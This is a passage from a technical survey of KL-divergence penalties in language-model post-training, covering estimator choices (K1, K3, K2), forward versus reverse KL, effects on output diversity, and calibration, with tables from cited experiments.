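Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. When A has a probability of 0.9, K1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the policy a bonus for writing B, which it writes too rarely. K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so subtracting it penalizes B more than A. K3 is popular partly because it is never negative, but that also prevents it from giving a bonus when it is used in the reward.

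When K3 is used in the loss, its average gradient comes entirely from the term r − 1, which was included only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show this by multiplying the term by a factor λ. The estimate of the KL stays correct on average for any λ, but the penalty becomes λ times as strong and vanishes at λ = 0. They call the effect incidental and treat K3 in the loss as a bug. They found losses of this kind in the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

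### How the four versions behaved

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They tried each combination at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Sequence-level reverse KL | Stable |
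| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

The collapses fit the two-token example, in which K3 in the reward drives the policy away from the reference. The gradient of K1 in the loss averages to zero, so it should have behaved like training without a penalty, and in some Qwen runs it did. The Llama model was unstable at every β except 0.1, probably because the gradient still adds noise to each update.

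Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6.2% higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss on two mathematics tests, and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%). These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 53% correct would count as 6%.

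Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. That version also beat K3 in the loss alone, and it did best on the science questions.

But the comparison changes more than bias. K1 in the reward is a sequence-level reverse KL, while K3 in the loss is a token-level forward KL, and the same β doesn't make them equally strong. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum under a forward KL matches the optimum under a reverse KL that has a larger β. Scores fell as β rose under both penalties, so K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it was the stronger penalty. In a further test, which trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, training with no penalty did best.

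Shah and colleagues also measured how the two stable versions changed the Qwen model. K3 in the loss kept forward KL lower, and K1 in the reward left the model with lower entropy. Both results are expected given the directions of the two penalties, but neither explains why K1 in the reward scored higher.

### Training on old responses

Large training runs are often asynchronous, with some machines generating responses while others update the model. The responses then come from a version of the policy that is several updates old, and none of the four combinations gives the exact sequence-level gradient.

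Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old and β = 0.005. Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. It was unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH with responses up to 10 updates old, and K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss on every test.

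In these runs the penalty mainly keeps training stable rather than preserving the reference model's abilities. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a clearer example. Its small models start from scratch, so they have no earlier abilities to preserve, and the penalty compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. Without that penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of a response.

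Zhang's method, KLPO, is built on this kind of reference. It fits the log-ratio between the current policy and the version that generated each response to a target derived from the reward, as in a regression. The KL enters through the target, so the choice between putting a separate estimate in the reward or the loss doesn't arise in the same form. KLPO also needs only one response per prompt, which helps when an agent takes minutes to finish a task.

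### When the direction makes a difference

In the two-token table, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss have almost the same gradient when A's probability is 0.6, but at 0.99 the K3 gradient is eleven times as large. Tang and Munos found a similar pattern in real models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH at β = 0.001, the correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given KL. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal.

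They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising reverse KL, so the two models started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, and sequence-level gradients reduced it faster still, while K3 in the loss made little progress. The test measured success by reverse KL, so it favoured methods that minimise reverse KL, but it does show that K3 in the loss fails to do what its users intended.

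So in earlier results, the mislabelled direction probably mattered little in short runs that stayed close to the reference, but it may have mattered a good deal in long reasoning runs, which move much further from it.

### Correcting K3

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the response. If the two versions are the same, this ratio equals one, so the estimate's value doesn't change. Its gradient does, because the program now differentiates the ratio too:

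( K3 + 1 − r ) ∇ log π_θ = ρ ∇ log π_θ

The r inside K3 cancels, leaving the reverse KL gradient for that token. Weighting by the ratio also corrects for sampling the next token from the old policy, though the prefixes still come from that policy.

DeepSeek's stated reason for the correction was stability more than the direction of the KL. Suppose the policy's probability of B falls to 0.001 while the reference's stays at 0.5. A sample of B then has r = 500, so ordinary K3 in the loss multiplies that token's gradient by 499. The correction reduces the multiplier to 6.2. DeepSeek reports that multipliers as large as 499 make updates noisy, and that these updates accumulate, degrade the model's later samples and destabilise training.

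Other fixes give the same token-level gradient. Schulman's third estimate, K2, is half the square of ρ. Its value is biased, but its gradient is ρ ∇ log π_θ, so it is correct in the loss when the policy itself generated the samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes an estimate with K3's value and K2's gradient, so that the reported KL is also correct.

K2 is safer than K3 for whole responses too, because K3 contains an exponential. If a response is 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, K2 is 200 but K3 is nearly 500 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 for this reason to train language models that fill in text in any order. Training with K2 was stable on Sudoku, where the choice of estimate was critical.

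### Less noise and a moving reference

A sampled estimate uses one token at each position. The program could instead compare the two models' whole next-token distributions, but doing so exactly takes a lot of memory, since modern vocabularies contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba's compromise, top-k KL, computes the contribution of the k most likely tokens exactly and estimates the rest from one extra sampled token, with a small correction that keeps the gradient unbiased.

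They combined this with a moving-average reference. After an update, the reference's weights become

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

The best setting was η = 0.99, applied every 10 training steps. At that rate the reference takes about 1,000 steps to absorb 63% of a lasting change in the policy. The moving reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests from 50.3% to 52.8%. Similarly, in the *ARMOR* experiments, performance deteriorated quickly when the reference was the original base model instead of the best checkpoint.

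The next table adds top-k KL to the search-engine experiment in which Zhang and Ba compared GRPO with WARP. Every row uses the moving reference, and top-k KL uses k = 32. The entropy term shifts some probability from the most likely tokens to the rest.

| KL penalty in the loss | Average accuracy over seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| K3 | 34.8 |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| Top-k reverse KL with entropy term | 42.5 |
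| Top-k forward KL | 42.3 |
| Top-k forward KL with entropy term | 42.4 |

K3 in the loss and top-k forward KL have essentially the same average gradient, so the difference of 7.5 points between them must come mostly from noise. That makes it hard to attribute the problems with GRPO's usual penalty to its KL direction. Forward KL beat reverse KL by almost six points, but a small push towards higher entropy removed the difference.

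Zhang and Ba conclude that the penalty should be applied per token in the loss, while Shah and colleagues recommend putting K1 in the reward. Neither team tested the other's preferred version under otherwise equal conditions. In both teams' results, K3 in the loss, the most widely copied choice, is worse than at least one alternative that is easy to implement.

With a moving reference, the penalty limits how fast the policy can change, but not how far it can eventually move from where it started. This may be an advantage when a program checks the answers, and a risk when the penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting a reward model's mistakes.

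### What laboratories do now

Recent open recipes range from no penalty to an exact KL over the whole vocabulary. DAPO uses no penalty. Its developers argued that a large departure from the starting model need not be suppressed if it improves reasoning, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Dropping the penalty also saves the memory a reference model would use.

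The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement", according to *GLM-5* (2026), but they used a KL again in the final stage. Successive stages of training had eroded earlier skills, so in the final stage the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints. The training signal for each token is the checkpoint's log-probability minus the model's, which is K1 with its sign reversed. This token-level reverse KL is used to recover skills after reinforcement learning, whereas older recipes used one to prevent their loss.

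DeepSeek still uses a penalty but varies its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends a weak penalty or none for some subjects, such as mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained specialists for its next model with GRPO, then merged them by having one student imitate more than ten teachers. The merging stage minimises reverse KL on the student's own responses. The company computes this KL exactly over the vocabulary because sampled estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. To save memory, it stores each teacher's final internal activations and reconstructs the probabilities from them when needed.

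Smaller projects have benefited from keeping a penalty, at least early in training. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learning to write database queries lost three quarters of its entropy within 40 steps when β was 0, and its accuracy levelled off. When β instead started at 0.005 and was lowered to 0.001 at step 40 and to 0 at step 80, the early collapse did not occur and accuracy kept improving for longer. Zhang and Ba likewise needed a small positive β to avoid collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

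### Rewards from human preferences

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. The choice of estimate may matter more with a fitted reward model, which can score nonsense highly. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a nonsense output that has a probability of one in a billion under the reference. K1 in the reward pulls the policy back with a gradient of 5.2, measured as in the two-token table, while K3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.5. If the output were a billion times rarer still under the reference, the K1 gradient would double and the K3 gradient would stay the same. K3 in the loss is therefore a poor substitute for the penalty that RLHF originally used.

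*GUI-Libra* (2026) is closer to training on human preferences, because it trains agents to operate apps and websites, where a program can only partly check whether an action was right. Runs with and without a KL penalty earned similar rewards in training, but without one the models got worse on separate tests as their training reward rose. With a small β, 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter models, performance held up better, and scores on recorded tasks also predicted success on live tasks more accurately.

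## Which choices keep a model's outputs diverse?

Forward KL usually leaves a model with higher entropy than reverse KL, but some of that entropy can come from bad answers or from the model having learned less. Results from reinforcement learning studies conflict on which direction works better, and most of the studies also change something else. Two methods that don't change the direction have clearer effects. One gives entropy its own weight in the penalty, and the other builds preference pairs that favour rare good answers.

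### Five measures of diversity

Researchers usually generate several responses to the same prompt and compare them. These are the most common measures:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities | Synonyms and mistakes raise it |
| Distinct-n | The share of n-word sequences that are different | It tends to fall as responses get longer |
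| Self-BLEU | Overlap in wording between responses (lower is more varied) | Paraphrases of one idea look varied |
| Semantic distance | How far apart the responses' embeddings are | The embedding model may miss differences that matter |
| Pass@k | The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts | Better accuracy raises it without any extra variety |

Measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment, training made the wording of outputs more varied but their meanings more similar.

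Pass@k is the hardest to interpret. Suppose two models each have 50% accuracy on a pair of problems. The first has a 50% chance of solving each problem, so its pass@16 is almost 100%. The second always solves one problem and never solves the other, so its pass@16 is 50%. The first model might still use the same method every time and make random arithmetic slips. Pass@k therefore measures how widely a model's chances of success are spread over problems, which is only indirectly related to how many different solutions it can write. It also rises with ordinary accuracy. If the chance of solving a problem doubles from 10% to 20%, pass@16 goes from 81% to 97%.

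### What preference training does to diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported that RLHF makes a model's outputs less diverse. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several studies that found a substantial loss of diversity on various linguistic measures, even with a KL penalty.

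Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, and it named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Changing the sampling temperature didn't solve the problem, because quality fell sharply. DPO made the answers even less varied, especially when the model generated new training responses as it went along. In that setup, the training data becomes less varied as the model's answers do.

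In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that loses diversity often solves more problems on the first attempt (pass@1), while its score over many attempts (pass@k) stagnates or falls below that of the model it started from. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training.

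### The case for forward KL in reinforcement learning

*The Choice of Divergence* proposes a remedy called Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL):

1. Before training, the reference model answers each question several times. Questions that it nearly always gets right count as mastered.
2. For each mastered question, the reference writes one more answer, which the program keeps if it is correct.
3. On the other questions, the policy learns from the reward with no KL penalty.
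4. On mastered questions there is no reward. The policy instead minimises forward KL, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, on the stored answers.

The experiments trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and writing database queries. DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k, and it preserved more of the models' skills outside the training tasks. Models trained with forward KL also produced solutions in several styles, while those trained with reverse KL used only one style.

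These results are useful, but they don't show that the direction of the KL was responsible. Forward KL on a stored answer has the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on that answer, so DPH-RL keeps training the policy on old answers while it learns new ones. An ordinary reverse KL penalty acts on the policy's own answers to every question. The comparison therefore changes the direction, the source of the text and the choice of questions at once.

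The source of the text may matter more than the choice of divergence. On a mastered question with no reward, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, the reference model. But stored answers stay in the training data even after the policy has stopped producing anything like them. The paper's theorem also supports rehearsing good answers more than it supports any one divergence, because it assumes that the reference's actions are at least as good as the policy's on average, and it covers Jensen–Shannon and α-divergences as well as forward KL.

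Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, use forward KL in a different sense. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), pulls the policy towards a target built from rewards, and the reference plays no part in that target. For a group of sampled responses with rewards r_i, the target and the policy's distribution over the group are

p_i ∝ exp( r_i / τ ) and q_i ∝ exp( average log-probability per token of response i )

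where τ is a temperature. DMPO adds the average squared difference between p_i and q_i to the GRPO loss. Li and colleagues chose squared error because forward KL can produce enormous gradients when q_i is close to zero.

They tested it on puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which have many valid solutions but few good ones. The quality ratio compares a solution with one from a standard solver and is zero if the solution is invalid. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and all figures are percentages.

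| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with images: valid solutions | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| Puzzles with images: quality ratio | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Text puzzles: valid solutions | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Text puzzles: quality ratio | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Six mathematics tests: accuracy | 42.5 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to exploring more kinds of solution. Dividing the quality ratio by the share of valid solutions gives the average quality of the valid ones. On the image puzzles, this average is 0.69 for GRPO and 0.70 for DMPO, so nearly all of the gain came from producing more valid solutions. On the text puzzles, it is 0.48 for GRPO and 0.51 for DMPO, which is better evidence of improved search. These are still averages over single attempts, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's.

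The formula for q_i may explain the lower entropy. With τ = 1, matching the target means that a response with 0.1 more reward gets an extra 0.1 nats of log-probability per token. Over 400 tokens, roughly the length of DMPO's responses, this adds up to 40 nats, which would make the better response about 10¹⁷ times as likely. A policy proportional to exp(r/τ) would make it only 1.1 times as likely. Li and colleagues claim that DMPO leads to this policy, but they overlook the averaging over tokens.

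DMPO pulls equally rewarded responses towards the same average token probability. But early in training, when all responses have similar averages, its new term raises responses with above-average rewards and lowers the others, much as GRPO does. The term may help mainly by making the model follow the reward more closely. Replacing the squared error with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a quality ratio of 38.6%, barely above GRPO's. That result is also hard to explain if DMPO's benefit comes from covering more solutions.

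### Where reverse KL did better

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise divergence from two models at once: the original reference and a recent copy of the policy. Their main method, DAR, needs both penalties to be reverse KL, so they compared directions in a version of PPO. They trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers and changed only the penalty towards the recent copy. With forward KL the model learned more steadily but ended with a lower reward in all three runs. They conclude that forward KL made the policy too cautious. (Their main text calls the two reverse penalties "forward", but the formulas are clear.)

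This experiment measured reward, not diversity. It may not have tested a forward KL penalty either. Let w be the recent copy's probability for a response divided by the policy's. The published formula subtracts a multiple of w log w from the reward. The average of w log w is the forward KL, but like K3, it gives the wrong gradient when training treats it as a reward. If the policy already produces a response more often than the recent copy does, w is below one and w log w is negative, so subtracting it rewards the policy for producing that response even more often.

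In the earlier two-token example, with A at 0.6, this term has a gradient of −0.10, while the correct forward KL gradient is +0.10. The term therefore pushes the policy away from the recent copy as strongly as the correct one would pull it closer. That ought to make training less stable, but that isn't what He and colleagues observed, so their code may differ from the formula.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares forward and reverse KL on mathematics, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and K3-type estimates. Averaged over six tests, pass@16 was 52.4% with reverse KL, 47.8% with forward KL and 49.5% with no penalty. Reverse KL scored higher on five of the tests, but forward KL scored higher on AIME 2025 (18.9% against 11.8%). The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high for mathematics. If so, the extra variety didn't raise the average score even with 16 attempts, where it should help most.

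However, the difference between directions is no larger than the effect of one technical change. K3 is never negative, so the researchers tried subtracting an average KL to stop it from penalising every token. This lowered reverse KL's score to 47.9%, almost the same as forward KL's original score. The choice between K1 and K3 also mattered most under forward KL, so forward KL's poor result may be due more to how they estimated it than to the objective itself.

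### Is it the direction or the data?

Distillation experiments can separate the two more cleanly because the student is trained to match a fixed teacher, without a reward. For the same reason, their results don't apply directly to preference training.

Token-level KL in either direction can be used with text written by either the teacher or the student. GRPO's usual K3 penalty, for example, resembles forward KL on the student's text. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations by training Qwen3-0.6B-Base to imitate Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics. They trained on either the first 128 tokens of each response or up to 4,096.

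The table averages results over both teachers and four tests. Accuracy is the percentage of single attempts that are correct. Pass@k is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, where k is three on the two larger tests and five on the smaller ones.

| Text from | KL | Accuracy, 128 tokens | Pass@k, 128 tokens | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Pass@k, 4,096 tokens | Response length, 4,096 tokens |
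|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward | 29.2 | 46.2 | 35.8 | 50.9 | 4,500 |
| Student | Reverse | 34.5 | 47.9 | 36.5 | 48.7 | 8,200 |
| Teacher | Forward | 30.7 | 46.4 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 4,600 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 32.8 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 46.5 | 7,800 |

After the longer training, using the student's text instead of the teacher's raised pass@k by 3.0 points on average, while switching from reverse to forward KL raised it by 1.4. Using the student's text also raised accuracy, but forward KL slightly lowered it. Forward KL's effect on pass@k was small but consistent. On the two larger tests, it gave a higher pass@k than reverse KL in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

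KL direction had a much larger effect on entropy and length than the source of the text, which made little difference to either. Over long training, reverse KL drove entropy close to zero, and students trained on their own text almost never stopped before the 8,192-token limit.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the students further with GRPO. Among the students that had trained for a long time on their own text with the 4B teacher, the reverse KL student's MATH500 score fell from about 45% to 36%, while the forward KL student's rose from about 40% to 45%. They conclude that the reverse KL student had too little entropy left to explore. Its inability to end its responses may also have hurt, because GRPO training cut them off at 4,096 tokens.

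Reverse KL did much better with a schedule that gradually lengthened the training text and stopped lengthening it if entropy fell too low. With the 4B teacher, this schedule raised pass@k from 48.3% to 54.1% and cut the average response to 2,700 tokens. The corresponding forward KL student, trained at a fixed length, scored 50.0%. With the 8B teacher, both students scored 51.8%. The better schedule thus helped pass@k at least as much as switching from reverse to forward KL. Mixing the two directions also worked, but only when forward KL had most of the weight.

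*Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared forward and reverse KL in a term used alongside GRPO. The term trains the model to solve problems without a written description of a useful strategy as it would if given one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 52.1% with forward KL, 50.9% with reverse KL and 49.9% without the term. Shi and colleagues argue that forward KL adds the suggested strategy without suppressing others. That is plausible, but the comparison measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model kept its other strategies.

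### Giving entropy its own weight

Reverse KL is the difference between two quantities:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses, which is large when the policy produces things that the reference finds unlikely. An ordinary penalty gives both the same weight. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the entropy by a separate weight α. Their objective is to maximise

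E[ r(x, y) ] + αβ H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The optimal policy is then

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/α) exp( r(y) / (αβ) )

This is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power 1/α and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling whole responses from it at temperature α. Solving for the reward, as in DPO, gives an implicit reward of αβ log π_θ − β log π_ref, so the method, H-DPO, needs only a small change to the DPO loss.

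Unlike the KL direction or β, α changes the balance between equally good answers. In the earlier three-response example, the reference produces one good answer five times as often as the other. The table shows how α changes this ratio and what Omura and colleagues measured in models based on Mistral-7B.

| α | Ratio of the two good answers | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
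| 0.8 | 7.5 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.574 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 1.113 | 0.364 | 0.590 |
| 1 (DPO) | 5.0 | 1.323 | 0.326 | 0.633 |
| 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.483 | 0.293 | 0.652 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.718 | 0.252 | 0.690 |

All three measures move steadily with α. Omura and colleagues were mainly interested in values below one. They show that reverse KL can fit a bell curve across both peaks of a target, even though it is expected to fit only one, and they wanted a sharper fit. Accuracy was highest with α at 0.9 or 0.95 on each of four tests. The gains over DPO ranged from 0.5 points on general knowledge to 2.4 on school mathematics, where the variation between runs was about as large as the gain. Their main accuracy comparison has no values above one, so it doesn't show how much the extra variety would reduce accuracy.

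Stewart Slocum and colleagues use the same separation of weights for the opposite purpose in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). They worry that an ordinary KL penalty exaggerates majority opinions. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives them equal probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log 4. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes A 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as B.

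Setting α = 10 would bring the ratio back to 4 to 1, matching how people are divided. But it would also raise every reference probability to the power of one tenth, making nonsense far more likely. A response that was a billionth as likely as a normal one would become about an eighth as likely. Moderate values of α are safer but correct only part of the exaggeration.

### Choosing rare good answers

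Lanchantin and colleagues leave the DPO loss as it is, with β = 0.1, and change the preference pairs. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), builds a pair in three steps:

1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put responses near the top of the reward range into one group and those near the bottom into another.
3. Choose the most unusual response from the top group and reject the most typical one from the bottom group.

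"Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, containing rare words, or rated as different from the others by another language model. If the groups contain only the best and worst responses, the method is the same as ordinary DPO, but groups that are too wide may promote mediocre answers.

In the random-person task, every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so most pairs compared a rare name, city or job with a common one. The researchers added some pairs with badly formatted answers to protect quality. DivPO's answers were up to 30% more diverse than the original model's and up to 46% more than those of DPO with fresh samples. Diversity in this task was the share of names, cities and jobs that were unique among 10,000 answers. For short stories, diversity rose by 75% with similar win rates.

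DivPO worked better when the model generated new responses during training, whereas ordinary DPO lost more diversity when it did so. A likely reason is that the DPO loss doesn't favor equal probabilities. Training on stored pairs keeps raising the probability of an initially rare name even after it has become common, but when the model generates new responses, a name that becomes too common starts to appear as the rejected answer.

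### Comparing penalties fairly

Some of the disagreement about direction comes from comparing penalties at the same β. In the three-response example at β = 0.05, the policy's entropy is 0.58 under forward KL and 0.45 under reverse KL. All the extra entropy comes from the bad answer, and reverse KL would also reach 0.58 at a higher β.

A model trained with a forward KL penalty can look more diverse just because it has moved less from the reference model. This probably happened in the f-DPO experiments. A fairer test would tune β separately for each direction and compare diversity at equal reward. Lanchantin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for DivPO and found that its outputs were more diverse than the baselines' at every level of quality.

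The type of reward matters too. With right-or-wrong rewards, as in most of the mathematics experiments, forward and reverse KL can reach the same optimum on any one prompt, so differences are more likely to come from β, noisy estimates or the source of the text. With a reward model the optima differ, but He and colleagues' experiment, the closest to this case, didn't measure diversity.

Training length can change whether forward or reverse KL gives higher pass@k. In the distillation study, reverse KL scored slightly higher than forward KL after training on 128 tokens, but lower after training on 4,096.

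The value of extra entropy also depends on the task. In mathematics, it helps only if it leads the model to solve problems it would otherwise miss. A request for a random person has thousands of equally good answers, and a model that keeps answering "Astrid" fails the task even though each answer is fine by itself.

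## How do these choices affect calibration?

Post-training usually makes models overconfident. A larger β slightly reduces this effect in DPO. There is very little evidence on whether forward or reverse KL is better for calibration.

"Calibration" has two meanings here. Usually, it means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It can also mean that a model's answers vary in the same proportions as people's preferences, so that if 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, the model suggests coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time. The KL penalty affects the second kind of calibration much more predictably than the first.

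### Measuring overconfidence

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

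A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model which always gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero but is right a quarter of the time.

### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had made the model's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern that occurs even when accuracy improves. One cause it gives, unrelated to KL, is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards guessing.

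Xiao, Hou and colleagues found expected calibration errors of 14% to 20% in preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. Further fine-tuning on questions with known answers cut these to between 2% and 7%.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and defined a "confident error" as a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.95.

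| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The exact figures are doubtful, because post-training lowers accuracy in these results but raises it in a breakdown by dataset elsewhere in the paper, and the ECEs also differ. ECE rises several-fold in both sets of results. The chat format accounts for some of the increase in confident errors, but in a test of three models without the chat format, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions.

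Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama-3.1-8B model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Stage | Answers with confidence of at least 0.95 (% of questions) | Share of these that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| After SFT | 14.4 | 8.0 |
| After DPO | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| After RLVR | 28.4 | 13.5 |

The share of confident answers that were wrong doubled during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Changing the KL penalty could therefore prevent only part of this overconfidence.

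Some overconfidence is easy to correct afterwards. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a confidence score based on token entropy had an ECE of 0.182 on 790 questions, and fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities reduced this to 0.021. But the curve doesn't change which answers get higher scores, and the original score ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rescaling also can't undo a similar loss reported by Huang and colleagues. A measure based on how much a model's sampled answers disagree ranked answers correctly 78% of the time for base models and 51% for post-trained ones.

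### Does staying close to the reference help?

Wang and colleagues, who introduced f-DPO, give a theoretical reason to think so. Their theorem limits how much a model's ECE can exceed the reference's:

ECE(π_θ) − ECE(π_ref) ≤ E[ 2√(2 KL) ]

The average is over prompts. The KL can be forward or reverse because the proof relies on a distance that is the same in both directions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

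The limit is also too loose to be useful. ECE can't exceed 1, and the right-hand side already reaches 1 at a KL of 0.125 nats. The DPO summarisation models in the HyPO experiments were 45 and 69 nats from their references. Even a KL of 0.01 nats would allow ECE to rise by 0.28.

Another problem is that the proof replaces ECE with an error calculated separately for each prompt. Suppose A is the right answer to one question and B to another, and a model gives each answer a probability of 50% on both questions. It is right half the time with 50% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Now suppose the model shifts to 51% on the wrong answer to each question. If it gives its more likely answer, it is always wrong with 51% confidence, so its ECE is 0.51. The KL between the two versions is only 0.0002 nats, and the theorem would allow ECE to rise by at most 0.04.

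Wang and colleagues also measured ECE while training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH with several divergences, including forward and reverse KL, at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. They compared the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses and counted the chosen one as correct. ECE grew during training, but less when β was larger.

They don't say which divergence gave the best calibration, and a ranking at equal β would be hard to interpret because forward KL DPO hardly learns people's preferences at β = 0.1, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its original calibration. Without a comparison at equal reward, neither direction has been shown to give better calibration.

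The evidence on β is better. Huang and colleagues started from a post-trained Mistral-7B model and trained it for one pass over 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, varying only β between runs. They also tried SimPO, a preference method with no reference model, and a version of DPO that stops training on a pair once its margin reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is uncertain about the first token.

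| Method | β | ECE | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 0.357 | 47.8 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.389 | 46.8 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.377 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.370 | 47.4 |
| DPO with a ceiling | 0.1 | 0.362 | 47.6 |
| SimPO | – | 0.390 | 45.4 |

Making β four times as large reduced the rise in ECE from 0.032 to 0.013. Both rises are small compared with the model's starting ECE of 0.357. The choice of data mattered almost as much. Training on Anthropic HH at β = 0.1 gave an ECE of 0.362. SimPO's result suggests that the reference model helps, but SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways, such as dividing log-probabilities by length.

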